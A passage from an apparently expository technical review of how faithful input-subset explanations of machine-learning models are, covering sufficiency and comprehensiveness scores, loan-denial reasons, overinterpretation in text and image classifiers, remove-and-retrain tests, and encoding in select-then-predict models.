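Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures conflict because faithfulness alone doesn't determine how to interpret the explanation as a claim about the model, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, or how to combine the results into one number. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* makes the related concession that no single way of treating the missing features fully captures a model's behaviour, which limits both the scores and the explanations.

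### Reasons for refusing a loan

If faithfulness doesn't settle these choices, Shanklin and colleagues look to the setting in which people use the explanation. Their example is the notice that a US lender must send to an applicant it turns down. The notice must state the "principal reasons", which must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues think a reference close to the approval line suits this setting better. The notice should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying, and one of the regulator's examples compares against applicants at or just above the passing score. The bank's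 procedure allows such a reference, but its illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor.

The setting gives less guidance on factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation (the share of available credit in use) together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, giving 2 to credit history and 2 to utilisation, so a notice that lists the two largest factors names late payments and recent applications. Correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If that figure is wrong due to a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

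The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores also disagree about this applicant. The four factors together add 9.5.

| Factors named in the notice | Risk added by these alone | Risk removed by correcting both |
|---|---|---|
| short history, high utilisation | 4 | 4 |
| late payments, recent applications | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| high utilisation, late payments | 3 | 7 |

The notice that lists late payments and recent applications scores better on sufficiency, while the one that lists high utilisation and late payments scores better on comprehensiveness. If the bank refuses anyone whose added risk is above 6, correcting only the utilisation figure would get the applicant the loan (9.5 − 4 = 5.5), but correcting only the late payments would not (9.5 − 3 = 6.5).

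Always naming the factors with the largest individual effects can fail when a decision is overdetermined. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if either of two bad factors would trigger the same penalty, a notice following this rule would credit neither. They leave the rule for joint effects open, but ask a lender that uses Shapley values to explain how that choice serves the notice's purpose of helping applicants find errors and improve.

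This seems right, but the setting determines only which statement about the model the explanation should contain. Whether that statement is true depends on the model, and even a well-chosen score can mislead if the model treats incomplete applications differently from complete ones. People may also optimise for the score itself. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) raised both scores without changing how well the models did their task.

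### Predicting what the model will do next

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) say that a faithful explanation helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. They tested large language models' written explanations of their own answers, not subsets of the input, but the principle applies to both.

A model first answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will answer about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

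gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases, and found gains of 11 to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. The benefit therefore didn't come only from sensible reasons that any capable model could give for the answer.

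In 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predicting models were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved.

How well a subset performs in such a test depends on which related inputs one chooses. This is much like choosing a filler for missing words. Mayne and colleagues used real cases that differed in at most two features. They criticise earlier tests for changing only one thing at a time, which can miss interactions, and for inserting random words, which produces unnatural text.

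A sufficient subset can help or mislead an observer, depending on how the observer reads it and on the test inputs. Suppose an observer learns that the toy model classified "excellent superb dull" as positive and that the explanation is "excellent". If the observer concludes that this word is enough, every prediction will be correct when the test inputs replace the other words with masks. Some predictions will be wrong if the test inputs contain the worst possible word, because "excellent", followed by that word and "dull", totals −3, so the model classifies it as negative. An observer who concludes that the model needs "excellent" will wrongly expect a negative answer when a mask replaces it.

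Successful prediction also doesn't show whether the second premise is true, because the lookup table and the toy model are equally predictable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* partly addresses this problem by requiring both that an attribution correctly predict the effects of altering the input and that the model have been trained on inputs altered in that way. By this standard, correct predictions about masked reviews are evidence of faithfulness only if the model was trained on masked reviews.

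## What a model's answer on an incomplete input shows

Anyone who calls a sufficient subset faithful assumes that the model processes the subset the same way as the whole input, even though the subset may look unlike anything in the training data. Researchers have tested this assumption on text and images.

### Questions cut down to one or two words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, shortened inputs by repeatedly deleting the least important word. They defined a word's importance as the fall in the model's confidence when that word alone is missing:

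importance of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i),

where f is the probability of the answer that the model gave to the full input. They computed the importances again after each deletion and stopped just before the answer changed. To find even shorter fragments, they added a beam search, which tries several orders of deletion side by side.

Each input in their three tasks had two parts, and they shortened only one. In SQuAD, a model marks the words in a paragraph that answer a question, and they shortened the question. In SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither, and they shortened the second sentence. In VQA, a model answers a question about a photograph, and they shortened the question.

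One SQuAD paragraph says that John Jacob Astor IV gave Tesla money to develop a lighting system, and that Tesla spent it on experiments in Colorado Springs. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model gave the right answer with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was only the word "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

This was typical, with fragments averaging 2.3 words for SQuAD, 1.5 for SNLI and 2.3 for VQA. The models' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. People did much worse with the fragments. They were tested on 200 examples per task that the model had got right, and their score on SQuAD fell from 80.6 with the full question to 31.7 with the fragment. When they had to choose between the fragment found by the search and one of the same length made by deleting words at random, they chose the search's fragment only about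 half the time.

However, the word "did" was not sufficient on its own, because the model still had the whole paragraph. It may have answered "Colorado Springs experiments" to almost any question about that paragraph, in which case "did" contributed nothing. This is the default decision from the earlier sections, but it is harder to notice here.

A search can also discard a word that ought to matter. In one example, a paragraph says where each of two football teams practised before the Super Bowl, and the question asks about the Broncos. The search deleted "Broncos" from the question first, and the model kept answering correctly with a confidence of about 0.9, although nobody could now tell which team the question meant. The name was therefore not necessary in the sense that removing it changes the answer. To find out whether the model used it, one would have to replace "Broncos" with "Panthers"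 and see whether the answer changed.

### Overconfidence as the explanation

Feng and colleagues attributed these results mainly to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the right answer on real examples, but doesn't penalise high confidence on nonsense. They also checked whether training for too long was the cause, but networks saved earlier in training gave similar fragments.

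Their remedy was to fine-tune each model to be unsure about fragments. They maximised

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃)),

where the first sum runs over ordinary examples x with correct answers y, and the second over fragments x̃ that the search had produced from the training data. H is entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers, and λ sets the weight of the second sum. Accuracy on full inputs hardly changed. The average fragment grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words for SQuAD, from 1.5 to 2.2 for SNLI and from 2.3 to 2.9 for VQA. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Fine-tuning on random fragments of the same lengths did not help.

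The table gives people's scores, which are percentages correct except for SQuAD, where the score measures overlap with the right answer.

| Task | Full input | Fragment | Fragment after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, "implies" | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, "neither" | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, "contradicts" | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

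The SNLI rows differ so much presumably because someone who can't make sense of a fragment chooses "neither".

The new fragments make more sense to people, so they are more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. Fine-tuning trained the models to have lower confidence on the kind of fragment that the search used to return, so the search now stops earlier. The models may process full questions as they did before.

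These 2018 networks lacked the pretraining on large amounts of text that later language models have. *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (2020) repeated the reduction with pretrained models, whose confidence matches their accuracy better. SQuAD questions still shrank from 11.5 tokens to between 2.3 and 2.7, and questions in another dataset, HotpotQA, from 19.0 to between 2.1 and 2.6. If overconfidence were the main cause, the pretrained models' fragments should have been clearly longer.

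Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment, including the human test, on the large language models of 2025 and 2026. Several studies come close:

- *FrugalPrompt* (2025) removed the 20% of a prompt's tokens that scored lowest for importance, and most models did about as well as before on four tasks. This is a much milder cut than Feng and colleagues made.
- *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) strips questions of more and more parts of speech before giving them to a model. Grammar decides which words go, so the test does not look for the shortest fragment that preserves the answer.
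- When Alfageeh and colleagues shortened the worked examples in prompts, the two largest models tolerated the most: they kept the content of their output with 79% and 86% of the characters gone, compared with 52% for a model with 8 billion parameters. Larger models are therefore not obviously less prone to this.
- *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gave language models the answer options of exam questions without the questions. They still beat chance, and their written reasoning often went beyond simple cues. Some of the same strategies also appeared in their reasoning when they had the question.

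The last result suggests that a model may handle a fragment partly the same way it handles a full input, as far as we can trust the written reasoning.

### Signals in the data

Alternatively, the fragments may look like nonsense only to people, and contain patterns that the model learned from its data and uses. The SNLI results give this some support. The people who wrote the second sentences accidentally left clues to the label in their wording, so a classifier that never sees the first sentence can still beat chance. Feng and colleagues also gave 150 of their SNLI fragments to a network of a different design, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. Two networks guessing independently among three labels would agree far less often, so the fragments can't have been mere quirks of the network that produced them.

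But a model that has the full input may not rely on a clue in the data, even one that is enough for a correct prediction. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a classifier had labelled correctly from the partial input alone and rewrote the missing context so that a different label became correct. A model that read the full input but relied only on the clue would keep its old answer. The full-input models they tested did use the context, even when the partial input strongly favoured the old label. A classifier that sees only part of the input has to rely on the clues in that part, so its success is weak evidence of how a classifier that sees everything makes its decisions.

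*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets, and to models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. Depending on the task and the data, some models given the full input still relied on only part of it. So neither reading holds for every fragment, and settling a particular case requires changing the rest of the input, not just deleting it.

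### Five per cent of an image

The best evidence that such subsets contain real signals comes from images. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied backward selection to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as birds and ships. They kept only the last 5% of each image's 1,024 pixels, or about 51, and gave the result to the same network. They then trained new networks only on such subsets and tested them on subsets of new images.

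The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly. Guessing would give 10%. ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16 are three common network designs.

| Design | Original network, full image | Original network, chosen 5% | Original network, random 5% | New network, chosen 5% | New network, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
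| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

The original networks lost almost no accuracy on the chosen pixels and were, on average, slightly more confident than on the full images. They did no better than guessing on random pixels, so not just any fragment is enough for them to give the right answer.

People classified images much less accurately from the chosen pixels than from full images, on which they reach about 94%. Four volunteers classified 100 images and got 19% right with 5% of the pixels visible, then 40% with 30%, and 68% with 50%. Comparing the volunteers with the new networks is a little unfair, because only the networks had trained on such subsets. But the original networks had not trained on such subsets either.

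Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that pixels that mean nothing to people give a network strong evidence for a class. They argue that overconfidence can't explain it, since new networks could learn to classify unseen images from these pixels alone. When they rescaled the networks' confidence to match their accuracy, the average subset ResNet18 needed for 99% confidence grew from 2.5% of the image to 3.5%, still far too little for a person to classify the image.

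But other networks mostly misclassified the same subsets. The ResNet18 used to select the pixels classified 94.8% of the test subsets correctly. Another ResNet18, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, got 25.8%, ResNet20 got 29.2%, and VGG16 got 27.5%. All of these networks classify more than 90% of full images correctly, so their shared success on full images doesn't come from a common sensitivity to these particular pixels.

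Carter and colleagues conclude that the images contain many patterns that each suffice, and that each network learns its own selection of them. That would fit the results, including the success of the new networks, which could learn the patterns another network had selected.

Another possible explanation for that success is that the choice of pixels reveals the original network's prediction. For both the training and test images, the search chose pixels that supported the class the original network predicted. Carter and colleagues avoided using the true labels in the search, but the predictions are right about 95% of the time, so a new network that learned to recover the prediction would nearly always get the label right too.

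Their own results fit this suspicion. New ResNet20 networks scored 94.9% on pixels chosen by a ResNet18, above the 92.5% that ResNet20 scores on full images. New ResNet18 networks scored only 92.5% on pixels chosen by a ResNet20, below the 95.2% that ResNet18 scores on full images. In both cases, the accuracy was close to the full-image accuracy of the network that had chosen the pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of a mask alone can reveal the class.

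The experiment shows that about 51 pixels can preserve a trained network's decision, and that these pixels and their positions together contain enough information to recover the class. It does not show that the original network relied on them when given the whole photograph, or that the pattern would be there to find if the original network had not selected it. We should also be careful about treating the new networks as stand-ins for the originals, because the new ResNet18 networks classified only 21% of full images correctly. Carter and colleagues point out that full images are unfamiliar to the new networks, and that these networks may use different features from the originals.

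Averaging the outputs of several networks made the sufficient subsets larger, and so did input dropout, which sets a random fifth of the pixels to zero in both training and testing. Carter and colleagues suspect that the average is confident only when several networks detect their own patterns at once. Averaging five ResNet18 networks also raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.1%. Input dropout lowered ResNet18's accuracy from 95.2% to 94.2% on ordinary images, but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on images with blur, noise and other damage.

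They count larger subsets as progress because people classify them more accurately. This again concerns plausibility, although the gain on damaged images is a real benefit. The size of the subsets may also matter for accuracy, because a network needed fewer pixels to reach a given confidence when it misclassified an image than when it was right.

Carter and colleagues found similar subsets on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. For a picture of a pizza, the pixels that sufficed lay mostly on the plate and the table behind it. But choosing the pixels carefully mattered much less here for the new networks, which could learn most of the same information from almost any tenth of the image. With the design Inception v3, they reached 71.4% accuracy on a chosen tenth of the pixels and 64.5% on a random tenth. When the right class only had to be among the network's five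 highest-scoring ones, accuracy was slightly higher on the random pixels (85.4%) than on the chosen ones (83.7%).

### Removing features and training again

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) had already used retraining to deal with unfamiliar inputs when comparing methods that rank pixels by importance. If masking the top-ranked pixels lowers accuracy, the pixels may have been important, or the network may just be bad at classifying masked images. Random masking shows how large the second effect can be. A network that classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly got only 0.5% right when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced by an average colour. Networks of the same design trained on such images got 63.5%.

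Their test, called ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under examination.
2. Replace the highest-ranked ones, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure how far accuracy falls on the altered test images.

A good ranking should cause a larger fall than a random one. Three popular gradient-based methods did worse than random ranking, although they had seemed to work when tested without retraining. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

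Hooker and colleagues showed why the retraining matters with a small artificial dataset of 16 features, only 4 of which carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the top-ranked features, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

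ROAR tests a different model from the one that needs explaining. Hooker and colleagues accept this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model. This is reasonable, because if the original had ignored those features, a new model could learn to do what the original did with the rest, and accuracy should not fall much.

The reply doesn't work in the other direction, because a retrained model can stay accurate without words that the original model relied on. Suppose that every positive review in a dataset contains both "excellent" and "superb", and that a model uses only "excellent". If we delete "excellent" everywhere and retrain, the new model will use "superb" and be just as accurate. Under ROAR, "excellent" would then count as unimportant, although the original model relied on it completely. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this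 problem and remove increasing shares of the input, expecting accuracy to fall suddenly once the last redundant feature is gone. This can show that a set of features was redundant, but not which of them the original model used.

Hooker and colleagues overlook this distinction when they take the 63.5% to imply that a small subset of features is sufficient for the "actual decision making". A random tenth of the pixels was plainly not sufficient for their original network, which scored 0.5% when given only those pixels. It was sufficient only for networks that had trained on such subsets. *GANMEX* (2020) accordingly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Such an indicator reveals little about why one network classified one image as it did.

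The opposite test corresponds to sufficiency: keep the highest-ranked pixels, mask the rest and train a new network. Hooker and colleagues also tried this and found that it hardly separated good methods from bad ones. This would be expected if new networks can learn from almost any small sample of pixels.

Retraining also has faults. The new networks can learn class information from the shape of the mask, as they may have done with the CIFAR-10 subsets. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR has a persistent bias related to how blurry an importance map is.

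### Accidents of training

On the usual account, given by Hooker and colleagues, unfamiliar inputs are a problem because, without retraining, one can't tell whether accuracy fell because information was missing or because the input was unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues reply that for one particular trained model the cause is unambiguous, since replacing the features changed the model's output. Asking how the model would have responded if it had trained on such inputs is asking about a different model.

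They see a problem because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. But if the model was never trained on an input like the masked one, the data did not determine its response. The response depends on choices and accidents unrelated to the task, such as the training settings and the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples.

In one example, a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain one of its decisions, we replace the word with a mask token and compare the two outputs. The training data contained no mask tokens, so it did not determine the model's output for the mask, yet every explanation depends on that output.

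Suppose the toy model was trained without masks, and two training runs leave it with different amounts for a masked slot, +0.5 in one and −1.5 in the other. The two models agree on every real review. When only "excellent" is visible, however, the first model's total is −1 + 3 + 1 = 3 and the second's is −1 + 3 − 3 = −1. "Excellent" is therefore a sufficient subset for the first model but not for the second, although both learned the same amounts for words.

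Hase and colleagues leave to later work the question of how much such accidents affect individual explanations. These accidents of training were the only difference between the two ResNet18 networks. Both handled full images well, but one classified 94.8% of the pixel subsets correctly and the other 25.8%.

To see how much the choice of filler matters, Hase and colleagues removed random words from SNLI sentences and film reviews in five ways. They tested ten copies each of the language models BERT and RoBERTa on both datasets, and treated a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the altered text was more familiar to the model. The two best methods were replacing the removed words with mask tokens and making the network's attention skip them. Replacing embeddings with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using mask tokens. Averaging over plausible replacement words was often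 more than 10 points worse than the best method. This last result may be misleading, because a fluent replacement can change what a sentence means, so a model could lose accuracy even on familiar text.

Their remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs as well as full ones. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy on full inputs by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. On incomplete inputs, accuracy improved by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of filler no longer made much difference.

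Feng and colleagues trained models to have low confidence on fragments, whatever they contained. Hase and colleagues instead attach the original label to each fragment, so that a model can learn how often each label goes with it. Ideally, the model's confidence would be low for "did" and fairly high for "excellent".

Training on incomplete inputs also changed the scores for explanations. For each example, Hase and colleagues tried up to 1,000 random subsets and kept the one with the best score. The table gives the average scores, in percentage points, for ordinary models and for models also trained on incomplete inputs. The datasets listed after SNLI involve answering questions or checking claims against a document.

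| Dataset | Sufficiency, ordinary (lower is better) | Sufficiency, extra training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ | −0.6 | −2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Evidence Inference | −17.1 | −12.7 | 42.8 | 26.5 |
| FEVER | −1.5 | −1.2 | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| MultiRC | −7.4 | −6.0 | 35.3 | 22.2 |

Comprehensiveness got worse on every dataset, and sufficiency got worse on SNLI. Hase and colleagues think the ordinary models' better scores are partly an artefact, since it is easier to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 with kinds of input it wasn't trained on. On SNLI, the search could always find a few words that left an ordinary model as confident as the full sentence did, but this became much harder once the model had been trained on fragments. That is good evidence that many of the earlier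 subsets were sufficient because fragments were unfamiliar to the model. But on the other four datasets, sufficiency changed little and stayed below zero, so a model can be more confident on part of a text than on all of it even after training on incomplete texts.

Like ROAR, this remedy has an important limit, because the extra training produces a new model. That model's decisions can be explained, which is enough if it is also the model in use, but the explanations don't apply to a model already trained in the ordinary way. Other researchers leave the original model unchanged and train a second one only to judge the explanations. Hase and colleagues object that the second model's responses may not reflect the first one's reasoning.

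Text from an unfamiliar source can also distort the scores. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained classifiers on one collection of reviews and tested them on another. In many cases the scores improved, though they had expected the explanations to become less faithful. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, the best method's sufficiency score (rescaled so that higher is better) rose from 0.32 on other Yelp reviews to 0.45 on sentences about films. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.23 to 0.41, so the method's lead over random choice shrank from 0.09 to 0.04. They recommend always reporting the random score too, which takes little work and would expose many misleading results.

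### Masking part of each word

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, try to avoid unfamiliar inputs without any retraining. Instead of removing whole words, they set some of the numbers in each word's embedding to zero. If an explanation gives word i a weight aᵢ between 0 and 1, the altered embedding is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ,

where eᵢ is a random list of ones and zeros and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. For the soft sufficiency score, each entry of eᵢ is 1 with probability aᵢ, so a word with a weight of 0.7 keeps about 70% of its numbers. For the soft comprehensiveness score the probability is 1 − aᵢ, so the most important words lose the most.

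Zhao and Aletras compared the soft scores with the usual ones by counting how often each score ranked a real method's explanation above random weights. They assume a real method is very likely to be more faithful than random weights.

| Score | Ordinary version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |

The soft versions did better, and researchers have adopted them. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports them alongside the ordinary scores for this reason. But choosing the winner at random would get 0.5 on this test, and soft sufficiency still falls below that, while soft comprehensiveness is barely above it. Either the scores are poor or the methods being scored were hardly more faithful than random weights, and this test can't distinguish between the two. It is also unclear whether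 a sentence of half-erased words is much more like the model's training data than a sentence with gaps.

The soft scores don't help with a subset explanation. A subset gives each word a weight of either 1, which keeps its whole embedding, or 0, which removes it, so the soft version becomes ordinary masking with zeros, one of the fillers that did badly in Hase and colleagues' comparison.

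## Subsets that encode the answer, and scores that can be gamed

A select-then-predict model has two parts: a selector, which reads the text and picks words from it, and a predictor, which receives only those words. This design seems to avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because the predictor receives only subsets in training as well as in use. Lei and colleagues' model of beer reviews was an early example, though the names "selector" and "predictor" come from later work.

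The two parts usually learn together. For a family of these methods, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, give an objective that amounts to maximising the average of

log p(y | x_S) − λ|S|,

where S is the subset that the selector picks from the input x, p(y | x_S) is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct answer y, and λ is a penalty for each selected feature. Without the penalty, the selector could simply pass on the whole text. Lei and colleagues' objective is similar. A word is either in the subset or not, so training can't adjust the selection gradually. Their method tries out random selections and makes the successful ones more likely. FRESH, a method that Jain and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains the selector and the predictor separately, one after the other.

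Researchers described select-then-predict models as faithful by construction. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, the literature accepts highlighted text as a faithful explanation if it was provably the predictor's only input. This guarantee tends to reduce accuracy. On IMDB film reviews, three select-then-predict models made 13 to 22% more errors than comparable models that received the full text. The guarantee also covers only the predictor. The selector receives the full text, and nothing in the objective prevents it from making the decision itself.

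### A full stop for "positive"

Suppose every review in a dataset contains at least one comma and one full stop, as in "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb." The selector processes the whole review, classifies it as positive, and passes only the full stop to the predictor. For a negative review, it passes only a comma. The predictor learns to label a full stop "positive" and a comma "negative", so it is nearly always right, although the explanation for this review's positive rating is only a full stop.

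Training can favour this arrangement. Let λ be 0.01. If the selector passes on "the acting is superb" and the predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.95, the objective is log 0.95 − 0.04 = −0.091. If the selector passes on only the full stop and the predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.98, the objective rises to log 0.98 − 0.01 = −0.030. The full stop is shorter, and it can give more accurate predictions because it encodes a decision the selector made from the full text. The explanation also gets a perfect sufficiency score, since the predictor's answer on the full stop is the model's answer.

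This is encoding, in which the choice of features gives away the label. Jethani and colleagues prove that encoding is the best solution in the common case where the input fully determines the answer and there are at least as many features as possible answers. The objective is then highest when the selector picks at most one feature. They also found encoding in practice, when a method called L2X classified 96.0% of handwritten digits correctly using a single pixel per image. The position of the chosen pixel can stand for the digit, even though one pixel can't show which digit someone wrote.

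EVAL-X, a separate evaluator used to detect encoding, is trained on random subsets that keep each feature with probability one half. Because the selection is random, it reveals nothing about the answer, so the evaluator can learn only from the visible values. REAL-X, introduced with EVAL-X, trains its predictor in the same way and lets only the selector learn which features to pick. INVASE trains the selector and predictor together.

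| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy, so the pixels L2X selected contained almost no evidence apart from their positions. ROAR wouldn't have exposed this, because retrained networks can also learn how the positions encode the answer.

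### Trojan explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanation" for one that carries information in a way its users wouldn't expect. The pattern of selected positions may reveal the label, as in the digits example. Punctuation or the number of capital letters may also reveal it, as in the full-stop example. The selector may also withhold all evidence for the other classes, which leaves one class as the default.

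They tested the first possibility by training another network to predict a model's decision from the pattern of selected positions, without the words. The table gives its accuracy as a percentage.

| Dataset | Guessing | Lei and colleagues' model | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 |
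| AG News (news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |

The patterns contain some information about the decision, and less when the selector and predictor are trained separately. This doesn't prove that the predictors used that information, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. A selector that chose words only for their meaning would also produce such patterns if, for example, unhappy reviewers tend to put their verdict at the end.

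A selector can also mislead by picking a sensible word. In one of their invented examples, a review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned that "Iran" goes with negative reviews, so it predicts "negative". But its training also rewarded it for picking the words that people pick, so it gives "disappointed" as the explanation. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction, and nothing in the explanation would lead a user to suspect this.

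Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order to predict, select, verify. The predictor first decides on the full text. A selector then looks for a subset, and the predictor runs on that subset to confirm that it gives the same decision. Because the predictor has already decided, the selector can't make the decision itself and encode it in the subset, and accuracy doesn't suffer. The result is a sufficient subset of the kind that Carter and colleagues search for. Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that the subset supports the decision. Other parts of the text may also have influenced it, so their method rules out encoding but gives up the claim that the model used nothing else.

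Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, want the selection to come before the prediction, with a selector that people can understand. They object that the verifying step runs the model on sentences with masked words, for which its output may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg partly anticipate this objection by also training the predictor on randomly masked texts.

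Zheng and colleagues agree that the selector is the weak point, and show how well it could hide a decision. Suppose an ordinary classifier reads the whole text. A selector then passes on the first word if the classifier's answer is positive and the first two words if it is negative, and a predictor learns to recover the answer from the number of words. This trick would be easy to notice, but the selector could instead pass on the three most positive words after a positive answer and the three most negative after a negative one. A single network could then learn to imitate the classifier and the selector together. The result would look like a model that gathers evidence and then weighs it, although the real decision would be as opaque as before.

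They also tested two trained models on film reviews by replacing one word with a synonym, such as "story" with "narrative". Even when the prediction stayed the same, the selected words changed in 34% of cases for one model and 23% for the other. In the first model, more than 70% of these changes involved words other than the replaced one. Students with a background in machine learning then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences, and got 45 of 80 right, about what guessing would give. This shows that they couldn't tell why the selector had picked one set of words over another. The instability doesn't show that the selectors were encoding anything, since a selector can switch between phrases when a review contains several adequate ones.

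### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn the idea into a statement about probabilities. An explanation method encodes if, for some subsets S and values a that it actually produces,

P(y | x_S = a, the method picked S) ≠ P(y | x_S = a).

The left side conditions on the selected words and on the fact that the method selected them, while the right side conditions only on the input containing these words in these places. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, every review contains a full stop, and the selector is right 98% of the time. For the full stop, the left side is then 0.98 and the right side is 0.5.

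The definition also covers a less obvious case, where the explanation omits a feature that determines which other features matter. In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative about a patient with chest pain. A selector that passes on only the relevant image has used the blood test without showing it.

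Puli and colleagues illustrate this with three coin flips, a, b and c, each 1 or 0. The label has a 0.9 probability of equaling a when c is 1, and of equaling b when c is 0. Suppose a method shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. If we know only that a is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7. If we also know that the method chose to show a, we can infer that c is 1, which raises the probability to 0.9.

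The table compares this method with three others. The third column gives the average log-probability of the correct label when predicted from the shown values alone, which EVAL-X estimates. Higher is better.

| What the method shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X score | Do the hidden features still predict the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b, depending on c | yes | −0.44 | no |
| always a | no | −0.61 | yes |
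| always c | no | −0.69 | yes |
| c, with a or b as appropriate | no | −0.33 | no |

ROAR checks only whether the label can still be predicted from what remains after removal, so it gives its best score to both the first method and the last. EVAL-X ranks the last method highest, but if an explanation may contain only one feature, it ranks the encoding method highest instead. This matters because people usually ask for short explanations. REAL-X has the same weakness. In one test, each image had four patches, and the colour of some patches determined which animal picture set the label. REAL-X, which could select only one patch, always picked the relevant animal and never showed the colour.

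Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty measures how much information the choice of subset gives about the label beyond the values in the subset, and it is zero exactly when the method doesn't encode. They prove that with a large enough weight on the penalty, every encoding method scores below every method that doesn't encode. In practice, other networks have to estimate the score and the penalty, and their errors can make the ranking wrong.

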